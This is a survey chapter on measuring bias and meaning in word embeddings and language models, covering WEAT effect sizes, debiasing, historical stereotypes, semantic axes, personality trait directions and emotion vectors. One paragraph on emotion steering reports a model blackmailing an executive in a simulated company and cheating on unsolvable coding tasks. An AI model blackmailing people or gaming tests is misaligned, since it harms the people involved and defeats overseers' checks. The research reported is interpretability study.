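The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

Suppose two flowers and two insects have the following cosines with two pleasant and two unpleasant words.

| Word | love | peace | filth | poison | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
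| daisy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| moth | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| wasp | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.17, gives a d of about 1.8. The maximum d is 2, when all the flowers have one score and all the insects have another.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a gap. It divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. With two words in each list, there are only six possible divisions, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in six. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions.

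The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how far apart they are. If every cosine in the table were a tenth as large, the gap and the standard deviation would both shrink to a tenth, and d would still be 1.8. With only one word in each list, d is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect may come from how the vectors are distributed, so an effect size means little without a permutation test.

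Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to existing 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took the word lists from published studies of people, and the table lists the effect sizes for the vectors alongside those from the human studies.

| Association | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
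| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| maths with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

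All eight associations have the same direction in people and in the vectors. Their sizes are not comparable, because one column measures variation among people and the other measures variation among words. The link between men and careers, for instance, is the weakest of the eight in people and the strongest in the vectors. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), compares the method to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, without being able to see how the writers differ.

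Cosine similarities between word vectors can reflect facts as well as prejudices. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer the occupation's vector was to female words than to male ones. This difference correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. A strong association with one gender therefore does not prove a prejudiced attitude.

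### Analogies and attempts to remove bias

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for gender stereotypes in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Nelson and Einhorn's *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* lists some of the words the team found closest to "she", such as "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and to "he", such as "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". The vectors also produced analogies like "woman is to nurse as man is to surgeon". When Bolukbasi's team showed 150 automatically generated analogies to crowdworkers, at least half the workers judged 29 of them to be stereotypes.

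These famous analogies are weak evidence, because analogy searches usually exclude the words in the question. When Malvina Nissim and colleagues dropped this rule in 2020 and asked for the word that is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man", the answer was "doctor". Bolukbasi's team instead searched for pairs of words whose difference runs parallel to the difference between "she" and "he", but their search also required the two words in a pair to be different. The comparison with employment figures avoids this flaw because it gives every occupation a score, which can be close to zero.

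Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. With a gender direction g of length one, they changed the vector of each word that ought to be neutral:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

Subtracting a word's projection on the gender direction g leaves "nurse" and "engineer" equally close to both ends of that direction. The share of generated analogies that crowdworkers considered stereotyped then fell from 19% to 6%.

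A small example shows what remains after the subtraction. The first entry of each vector represents gender, and the second is positive for words that often appear near "caring" and negative for words that often appear near "machine".

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| nanny | (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| mechanic | (−0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

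No word has a gender component any more, but the second entry still divides the words as before. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found the same in real word vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used a program to sort their "debiased" vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original division for more than 90% of the words. Gender stereotypes evidently affect a large part of the vocabulary, and removing one direction does not remove them.

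### A century of stereotypes

If word vectors reflect associations in their training text, vectors trained on old texts should reflect the associations of that period. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), using a separate set of vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on historical American texts. They compared each occupation's distance from the average vector of words for women with its distance from the average vector of words for men, then checked the results against the census.

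In vectors trained on recent Google News articles, this measure accounted for half of the variance in women's share of occupations in 2015 (r² = 0.499), and occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. The historical vectors were noisier, with an r² of only 0.12 in the worst decade, and balanced occupations were closer to the words for men in every decade. A single regression line for all decades (r² = 0.24) still fitted almost as well as a model with a separate term for each decade (r² = 0.30), so a given score meant roughly the same share of women in the 1920s as in the 1980s. The average score across all occupations closely followed women's entry into the workforce, but the scores are a poor guide to any single occupation because the single line leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.

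Garg and colleagues also separated stereotypes from employment. They used each occupation's share of women to predict its gender score in the Google News vectors, and separately to predict crowdworkers' ratings of how strongly people associate the occupation with men or women. The errors in the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.81, whereas they would be unrelated if the vectors reflected only who does which job. An occupation that was more feminine in the vectors than its workforce would suggest was usually also more feminine in people's judgement. This is the best evidence in these studies that word vectors contain social attitudes as well as facts about society.

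The results for personality words are weaker. In 1977 and 1990, psychologists asked people how strongly they associated hundreds of adjectives with men or women. The vectors for the 1970s and 1990s agreed only loosely with those ratings, with r² values as low as about 0.10. The adjectives' associations with women changed more between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. Single words are less reliable evidence of changing attitudes. "Hysterical" fell from the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 to outside the top hundred in 1990, yet in the Google News vectors it is more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is.

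Garg and colleagues used common surnames to study ethnic groups. The score moderately predicted the share of Hispanic workers in an occupation (r² = 0.28) but barely predicted the share of Asian workers (r² = 0.07). The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. They checked the results against surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 of Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people. Changes in the vectors accounted for nearly half of the variance in how the students' stereotypes changed from 1933 to 1969 (r² = 0.47), although this comparison covers only a handful of adjectives. The method did not work for Black Americans, because too many of them share surnames with White Americans.

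### Axes of class

Gender has two obvious lists of words, but social class combines money, education, taste and standing, which do not always go together. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, therefore gave each aspect its own semantic axis. A semantic axis is the average difference between the vectors of opposed words:

affluence = average of (rich − poor), (affluence − poverty), (priceless − worthless), …

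This is the difference-of-means method applied to words. The cosine between a word and the axis then places the word between the two poles.

Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans to rate 59 foods, sports, jobs and other items from 0 to 100 on class, gender and race, to find out whether people would place the words similarly. The table shows how their ratings correlate with the words' positions on the axes.

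| Training text | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender axis works in all three corpora, but the race axis depends heavily on the corpus. One reason is that the Google Books text was all in lower case, so "Black" as an identity became the same word as the colour. The race axis also had only five usable word pairs in that corpus. The 2018 preprint of the study used only four pairs and reported a correlation of 0.17. Axes with few pairs are generally less reliable, although Kozlowski and colleagues found little difference between 10 pairs and 40. They left race out of their historical analysis.

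For the older texts, they used ratings from 1958, in which 30 college students judged hundreds of words on 20 scales such as kind–cruel and hard–soft. For 349 of these words, the ratings on every scale correlated with the words' positions in vectors trained on books from the 1950s. The correlation was above 0.6 on six scales and lower on scales like rounded–angular, where the students had put most words near the middle.

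Kozlowski and colleagues measured the angles between the axes in each decade of the twentieth century. Most relations between the aspects of class hardly changed, except those involving education. Education's link with affluence was weak in 1900, but by the end of the century it was stronger than that of any other aspect. In the first half of the century, the link existed only because words associated with education were also associated with cultivation. With position on the cultivation axis held constant, education had a slightly negative relation to affluence. By the 1990s the relation was strongly positive even with cultivation held constant. Individual words also moved a great deal, and the positions of 50,000 common words in the 1900s correlated with their positions in the 1990s at only 0.6 to 0.7.

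Affluence leaned towards the feminine end of the gender axis, although men earned and owned more. "Perfume", "jewels" and "gems" were among the ten nouns most associated with affluence in the 1900s. The vectors thus reflect how wealth was written about, and people who write books are not a random sample of Americans. Kozlowski and colleagues also warn against explaining every result after the fact. At the end of the century, "patient" was one of the words closest to the worker end of the worker–owner axis. This may well be an accident, even though a reason would be easy to invent.

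Researchers can also combine vectors to study groups that belong to two categories at once. Nelson and Einhorn describe a 2021 study that applied this method to nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. The vectors for both Black and White women were closer to words about domestic life than the vectors for men were, but those for Black women were closer to words about the economy, and those for White women to words about culture.

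In all of these studies, researchers choose which words to test, so they miss any bias they don't think to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of caste, which an American researcher might not consider even if the vectors discriminate between Indian surnames. Its method groups names automatically and searches for the words that set each group apart. Crowdworkers confirmed that the associations it found largely matched human stereotypes, so the main findings do not depend on researchers picking convenient words.

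### Rare names and unpleasant words

The 2018 preprint argued that a word's frequency should hardly matter, because its position depends on the contexts it appears in. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) gave reason to doubt this in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, trained one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued the training separately with 500,000 tweets from each. In each resulting model, they used the association test to measure how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were.

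Areas with more bias in their tweets also had more biased residents, with a correlation of 0.23 for both the IAT and openly stated feelings. These links remained significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, education, population and region. But when they controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the coefficients fell to 0.06 and 0.10 and were no longer significant.

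People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to group words of similar frequency. Suppose the first entry of a vector is pleasantness and the second is frequency, so that "love" is (1, 1) and "filth" is (−1, −1). A common name with no emotional content is (0, 1), and a rare one is (0, −1). The common name has a cosine of 0.71 with "love" and −0.71 with "filth", so its association score, the difference between the two, is 1.41. The rare name's score is −1.41. The test would show a strong preference for the common name even though both names are neutral. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas appear prejudiced regardless of their residents' attitudes.

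This also explains a strange result in the same data. Areas whose residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys had less bias in their tweets, with a correlation of −0.19. The case is less clear for residential segregation, whose coefficient lost significance but was −0.12 both with the usual controls and with the control for name frequency.

The objection is most serious for comparisons between groups of different sizes. It casts doubt on Caliskan and colleagues' result for African American names, especially because they had to drop some of those names for being too rare. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, which found that bias against minority names was closely related to how rare the names were. Differences between languages need the same check, because the test words may be more common in some languages than in others. *Gender stereotypes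 embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, for example, applied translated word lists to 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 web corpora.

Word frequency is a much less likely explanation for the results on occupations. It could produce a correlation of 0.90 with employment figures only if job names became steadily rarer or more common as the share of women in those jobs rose. It also would not explain why the vectors differ from the census in the same direction as people's judgements do.

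Even a real association in the vectors may have no effect on an application that uses them. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found no meaningful correlation between the bias in word vectors and the bias in the applications built on them.

### Osgood's three factors

The 1958 ratings came from a tradition that the psychologist Charles Osgood started. In his method, the semantic differential, people rate words on scales between two opposites. They might say whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or "rough". Osgood found that three factors accounted for much of the variation across the scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or sluggish). A word that people rate as beautiful usually also gets high ratings for kind and honest, because all three scales largely measure evaluation.

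The three factors capture only part of a word's meaning. When Osgood and colleagues chose scales with unrelated meanings, the factors accounted for only a small part of the variation. Osgood concluded that the method captures a word's emotional meaning and misses much of the rest. Word vectors support this. The 2018 preprint reports that in the Google News vectors, the direction with the most variance accounts for only 3.65% of the total. The gender axis accounts for 0.57%, and the race and class axes each account for slightly less. An average direction in 300 dimensions would account for 0.33%, so even the most familiar social distinctions account for little of the variance.

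### The same axes in large language models

Researchers often test social associations in current language models through prompts. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch street language with many words from Sranan, Moroccan heritage languages and English. Human participants took an Implicit Association Test, and the models matched words to groups of people in response to a prompt. Both associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that "implicit" refers to automatic mental processing in people, while for models it describes only an indirect way of asking.

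Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined the activations themselves in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. Their human data came from a modern repeat of the 1958 survey, with 1,750 respondents chosen to resemble the US population. About 24 people rated each of 360 words on each of 32 scales, including new social ones such as free–unfree.

A language model has no single vector for "piano", so Kozlowski and Boutyline gave the models four prompts about each word, such as "Tell me about piano", and averaged the activations. They took these from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, well before the output. They built each axis from ten pairs of opposites, as in the earlier work on class.

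The positions of the 360 words on the axes correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. The small model matched the ratings slightly better than the large one. When respondents gave similar ratings on two scales, the corresponding axes also had a high cosine similarity. Two language models can give identical outputs and still have different cosines, so this result would be weak evidence if it came from a single model. Kozlowski and Boutyline found similar results in two Qwen models, which come from another company, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

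Next they looked for Osgood's factors. The first three principal components of the 32 axes accounted for more than 45% of their variance in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. If the axes were perpendicular and equally long, the share would be 3/32, or 9.4%. The axes overlap far more than they would by chance, though less in the larger model.

The models' components match Osgood's factors only partially. The first component is evaluation in both the survey and the models, but the second and third do not correspond one to one, so no model component can simply be labelled potency or activity. Together, the models' three components span a space similar to the survey's. Kozlowski and Boutyline showed this with canonical correlation analysis, which rotates both sets of components until they match as well as possible. Because this procedure guarantees some agreement, the result is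 weaker evidence than the direct match on evaluation.

Evaluation may also be prominent partly because of the choice of scales. Most everyday pairs of opposites have one end that people like and one they dislike, so an axis from "ugly" to "beautiful" will include some of the difference between bad and good. Because the human ratings have the same overlap, the survey cannot be used to determine whether it comes from the concepts or only from the words available for them.

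The overlap affects what the models do. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked whether they associated a word more with one opposite or the other, for example whether "piano" was more soft or hard, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then repeated the question while steering the word along a different axis:

w′ = w + 0.33 · ‖w‖ · f

Here w is the activation at the word and f is the steering axis, scaled to length one. Suppose the axis for beautiful has a cosine of 0.6 with the axis for soft. Adding a third of the activation's length in the direction of beautiful then moves the word towards soft by about 0.2 of that length (0.33 × 0.6). This shift follows from arithmetic, but it was unclear whether the model's answers would change accordingly, particularly because the steering changed only the word's own tokens and not the position where the model gives its answer.

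Steering a model along one axis also changed its answers on other axes, and the change was larger when the cosine between the two axes was higher. A developer who steers a model towards one quality should therefore expect it to shift on related ones, and can estimate which from the angles. In the 70B model these side effects were much smaller, but the intended effect was also smaller, by a factor of about ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model resists steering in general, rather than keeping its concepts further apart. But its axes also overlap less, which suggests that it may do some of both.

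## Personality traits and emotions inside language models

Osgood's scales can rate anything, whereas personality psychologists start from words that describe people, such as "generous", "stubborn" and "shy". According to the lexical hypothesis, languages develop words for the differences between people that matter most in everyday life, so a list of a language's trait words is also a rough list of those differences. Francis Galton estimated in 1884 that English has at least a thousand words for character, and in 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled an inventory of 18,000 English terms. Trait words apparently exist in all languages (Del Prado, 2007).

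Psychologists then had people rate themselves or others on such words, and factor-analysed the ratings. Over half a century, they reduced the list to the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience. Studies in several languages found a six-factor alternative, called HEXACO, so the number of factors is open to argument.

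Other psychologists study what people assume about one another. Someone who hears that a new colleague is warm will probably expect her to be generous too, even without having seen any sign of it. Psychologists call these expectations implicit personality theory. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues used people's judgements of how similar trait words are to draw a map that placed similar words close together. The map had two main axes, one from socially bad to socially good and one from intellectually bad to intellectually good. Later researchers called them warmth and competence. Text contains plenty of evidence both about how people differ, which the Big Five are meant to describe, and about how they judge each other, which warmth and competence describe.

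### Trait directions from fictional characters

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model relates traits to one another as people do. Their human data came from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers had given 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 fictional characters. Each rating placed a character between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers dropped scales about things like appearance and occupation, and scales on which too few characters scored near the ends. For each remaining scale, they averaged each character's ratings, typically from 26 volunteers, and then correlated every pair of scales across 2,000 characters. Two scales correlate highly if characters who score high on one usually score high on the other.

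The researchers used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For each scale, a second language model wrote ten everyday situations in which people at the two ends would act differently. Qwen then described what it would do in each situation, playing a character with one of the traits, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". Each end had five characters, and each character gave three answers per situation, for a total of 150 answers per end. A third model scored how clearly each answer expressed the trait, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They then computed the scale's direction as the difference between the two ends' mean activations at layer 20. This worked for 385 scales.

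Researchers can compare the relations among directions with the relations among ratings, even though they cannot directly compare a direction with 3,584 entries to a list of 2,000 average ratings. A simple example with three scales and invented correlations shows how.

| Pair of scales | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| warm–cold and friendly–unfriendly | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| warm–cold and precise–vague | 0.0 | 0.1 |
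| friendly–unfriendly and precise–vague | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The correlation between the two columns of numbers is 0.97, even though the model's values cover a smaller range. This is the Mantel correlation, which compares two tables of similarities. Across all 73,920 pairs of the 385 scales, it was 0.77. The pairs are not independent, because each scale occurs in 384 of them. Geng and colleagues therefore shuffled the model's trait labels 10,000 times to see what correlations would arise by chance. The shuffled correlations were close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

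Near-synonyms could inflate such a figure. A model that has learned only that "mad" is the opposite of "glad" and "grumpy" the opposite of "cheery" will get many pairs right without representing personality more broadly. Geng and colleagues therefore grouped the scales that volunteers had treated as nearly interchangeable and removed every pair within a group. The correlation over the other 58,623 pairs was still 0.71. The match was best for scales like empath–psychopath and close to zero for a few that hardly apply to most characters, such as Coke–Pepsi and insider–outsider.

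Principal component analysis of the 385 directions found two dominant axes. The first accounts for 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable, precise and diligent from ignorant, vague and lazy. The second accounts for 22% and separates warm, kind and cheery from cold, cruel and grumpy. The third accounts for less than 10%. Geng and colleagues identify the first two with competence and warmth by reading the scales with the largest weights, which is a looser comparison than the Mantel correlation. The first axis also separates large vocabularies from small ones, and since the directions come from written answers, it may partly reflect prose style. The overall match doesn't depend on that axis alone, because the Mantel correlation is still 0.61 when the axis is removed from every direction.

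### Were the characters a shortcut?

The match between the directions and the human table may be partly circular, because both depend on the volunteers' ratings. For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues wrote prompts using the five characters whom the volunteers had rated highest or lowest on it. If the most cunning characters are also ruthless, answers in their voices will be ruthless as well as cunning, and the "cunning" direction will tilt towards ruthlessness. The human table links the two traits in the same way because it comes from ratings of the same characters.

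Geng and colleagues repeated the extraction with prompts that gave only the trait and with prompts that gave only the character. All three methods worked for 220 of the scales, so they can be compared fairly on those.

| Prompt | Mantel correlation on the same 220 scales |
|---|---|
| character and trait | 0.775 |
| character only | 0.707 |
| trait only | 0.635 |

Without names, the variance that the two tables share falls from about 60% to about 40%, which is still a substantial match. Circularity may not explain the whole drop. A named character gives the model a specific role to play, and the prompts with names produced more usable answers, so they may also have given cleaner directions.

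When Qwen had no character to play, it often declined to act out the harmful end of a scale, so 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable answers. The 220 scales in the test without names therefore cover good and evil less well than the rest of personality, although people's impressions depend heavily on these traits.

As another check, Geng and colleagues built separate directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters. These directions had a median correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.003 for directions of different traits, so they evidently capture more than the individual characters. But the correlation doesn't show that they capture only the intended trait. If all five of the most cunning characters are also ruthless, five separate directions for cunning will all include ruthlessness.

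The directions also worked on a different kind of text, lines spoken by 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. Geng and colleagues projected Qwen's activations for these lines onto all 385 directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. The lines contained almost no trait words, although Qwen may have recognised some of the more famous lines. The method's errors arose because it picks up how a character talks. For example, it rated Aladdin as studious and disciplined because of his clever talk, while the volunteers saw him as a spontaneous goof-off.

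All of this comes from one model, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether Qwen's behaviour depends on the directions at all.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did test this for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's new fence or a rejected scholarship application. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and the like.

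The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all the emotions, which removes what the stories have in common. Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, the researchers collected activations from emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components that account for half of the variance in those activations. They then subtracted the emotion vectors' projections on those components, much as Bolukbasi's team had subtracted the gender direction from word vectors. The main findings also held for the uncleaned vectors.

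The vectors respond to what a text implies as well as to its words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the 8,000-milligram dose, which is life-threatening.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15%. An earlier study had collected human ratings for 45 of the same emotions. Positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. In some layers, arousal is spread over the second and third components.

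Sofroniew and colleagues find this result unsurprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model might show a similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. Valence is also close to Osgood's evaluation factor, which appears in nearly every space of word meanings. The two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so they don't capture most of what distinguishes one emotion from another in the model.

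The researchers wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (r = 0.71) and lower when they activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (r = −0.74).

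They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins 77% of its comparisons, and one that trails by 303 wins 15%. Across 35 vectors, a vector's original correlation with the scores was a good predictor of the size of its steering effect (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, but how they do so is less clear. The steering acted on the description of the activity, so it may have made the activity itself seem more hostile rather than causing anything like a change of mood.

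The vectors also affect more serious behaviour. In one scenario set in a simulated company, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less frequent, so valence alone does not explain the effects. In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the "desperate" vector increased cheating, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the model's writing.

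Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not show any subjective experience. Unlike a person's moods, the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, and the same vectors respond to the feelings of the user, of Claude and of characters in a story. A high reading of "desperate" therefore shows that desperation is relevant at that point in the text, but not whose desperation it is. The researchers also trained a probe for emotions that a speaker has but is not expressing. It did well on held-out dialogues of the kind it was trained on, but in ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The vectors also capture emotions as Claude writes them, because Claude wrote all the stories they were derived from.

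### Predicting answers from the wording of questions

Personality questionnaires consist of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". Respondents rate how well each item describes them, and psychologists factor-analyse the correlations between the answers. An embedding model can turn the items into vectors, and the cosine similarities between these vectors form a table of the same shape as the table of correlations. If the two tables agree, part of the questionnaire's structure can be recovered from the wording of its items, without any answers.

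*semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) reviews a decade of such comparisons. In 2014 Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues used early, word-based methods and found that similarity of wording explained 47–79% of the variance in the correlations between items of workplace surveys. With the same methods, similarity of wording explained almost nothing in a Big Five questionnaire. Björn Hommel and Ruben Arslan did better in 2025 with a model that embeds whole sentences. After an adjustment for sampling error, its predictions for new items correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between items, and at 0.84 with those between scales. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items on par* (2025) describes a similar model by Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata.

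Both of these models had received extra training on correlations from earlier surveys, 200,000 pairs of items in Wulff and Mata's case. They had therefore learned something about how people answer, so their success isn't evidence of how much structure is in the wording alone. Yanitski and Westbury used an embedding model without such training. They applied it to a standard set of 50 Big Five items and compared the result with the answers of 874,434 people. Similarity of meaning and similarity of answers had a correlation of 0.46, or about a fifth of the variance. They kept five factors, although their criteria tied between five and six. The factor for openness was nearly identical in wording and answers, with a congruence of 0.92 out of 1, but the one for agreeableness reached only 0.52. Items about sociability and kindness were mixed together.

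Much of the mismatch between embeddings and people's answers comes from items with opposite meanings. "I don't talk a lot" measures extraversion in reverse, so people who agree with it tend to disagree with "I am the life of the party". Answers to the two items are negatively correlated, but the sentences are about the same topic and have similar embeddings. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, opposite items from the same trait had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, nearly the same as the 0.57 for items from different traits.

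Multiplying the reversed item's embedding by −1 doesn't work well, because it also flips the parts that have nothing to do with the speaker's attitude. Suppose the first entry of an embedding is common to all sentences, the second represents the topic of parties, and the third represents whether the speaker likes them. The reversed item might be (1, 1, −0.3), and an unrelated item (1, 0, 0). Their cosine is 0.69. After the flip, the reversed item is (−1, −1, 0.3) and the cosine is −0.69, so it now resembles the opposite of an unrelated sentence. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting one end of each scale from the other, which cancels what the two ends share.

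The disagreements between wording and answers are the most instructive. Kojima and colleagues (2026) analysed 145 items about psychiatric symptoms in Japanese. A general factor was almost the same in the wording and the answers, with a congruence of 0.97, but insomnia and physical symptoms formed a factor only in the answers. These symptoms probably occur together in people, perhaps for bodily reasons, even though people describe them in different terms. Enrico Toffalini and Tommaso Feraco found a similar asymmetry in a questionnaire about character strengths completed by 31,697 people. Every factor model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the models that did not fit the wording.

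### Do trait ratings describe people or words?

The meaning of these matches depends on a dispute that began long before language models. In 1965, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade warned scientists against confusing "propositions about the world with propositions about language". He and Richard Shweder argued that personality psychologists had made this mistake. When people rate someone from memory, they can't recall hundreds of acts, so they fill the gaps with traits that seem to belong together. Someone who remembers a boy as talkative also rates him as loud, because the two words are close in meaning. Shweder and D'Andrade called this systematic distortion.

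Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe the studies that Shweder and D'Andrade relied on. Observers recorded behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. Judges also estimated how similar the categories of behaviour were in meaning. Each set of data gives a table of relations between categories, and Shweder and D'Andrade compared the tables from seven studies.

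| Tables compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| ratings from memory and similarity of meaning | 0.75 |
| recorded behaviour and similarity of meaning | 0.26 |
| recorded behaviour and ratings from memory | about 0.25 |

One of the older data sets comes from a summer camp for boys in 1931. In the observers' records, loud expressions of delight or disapproval had almost no correlation with talking a lot at the table (r = 0.08), but in the later ratings the correlation was 0.92. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organised into the traits that ratings seem to reveal.

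Romer and Revelle replied that the fault lay in the records. An observer typically put each act into only one category, so an act recorded as "advise" did not also count as "suggest", even if it was both. If eight acts are each recorded under a different one of eight categories, any two categories have a correlation of −1/7, about −0.14, even if they are near-synonyms. Later ratings don't have this restriction, because the rater scores each person on every category. In Shweder and D'Andrade's own data from 1980, "advise" and "suggest" had a correlation of zero in the records and 0.51 in the ratings.

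To test the explanation, Romer and Revelle showed eight graduate students 32 descriptions of behaviour, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose the best of eight trait labels for each description, and the other four scored every description on all eight. Everyone then rated the characters from memory.

| Tables compared | One label per description | Scores on all eight |
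|---|---|---|
| ratings from memory and similarity of meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| immediate records and similarity of meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| immediate records and ratings from memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had reported reappeared with single labels but not with full scores, and with full scores memory added no distortion that wasn't already in the records. This is a serious objection to the older figures, but it does not establish that traits exist. The students never saw anyone behave; they read sentences that already contained trait words, about characters whom the researchers had made consistent. The experiment shows that similarity of meaning influences how people first describe an act, but it does not show whether real acts fall into the same pattern.

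Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, hypothesized that the distortion can affect adjectives for traits but not verbs for particular acts. The recent results are consistent with this. Geng and colleagues used mostly adjectives and found a Mantel correlation of 0.77, while Yanitski and Westbury used items that mostly describe what a person does and found a correlation of 0.46. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the type of word may explain little of the difference.

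In today's version of the dispute, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) distinguish five reasons why two ratings may correlate (*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*).

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| a common cause | a brain injury leads to both headaches and dizziness |
| one characteristic causes another | a person who gets into fights loses jobs |
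| shared meaning | "punctual" and "reliable" both depend on how late someone is |
| the rater's attitude | an attractive person also gets high ratings for intelligence |
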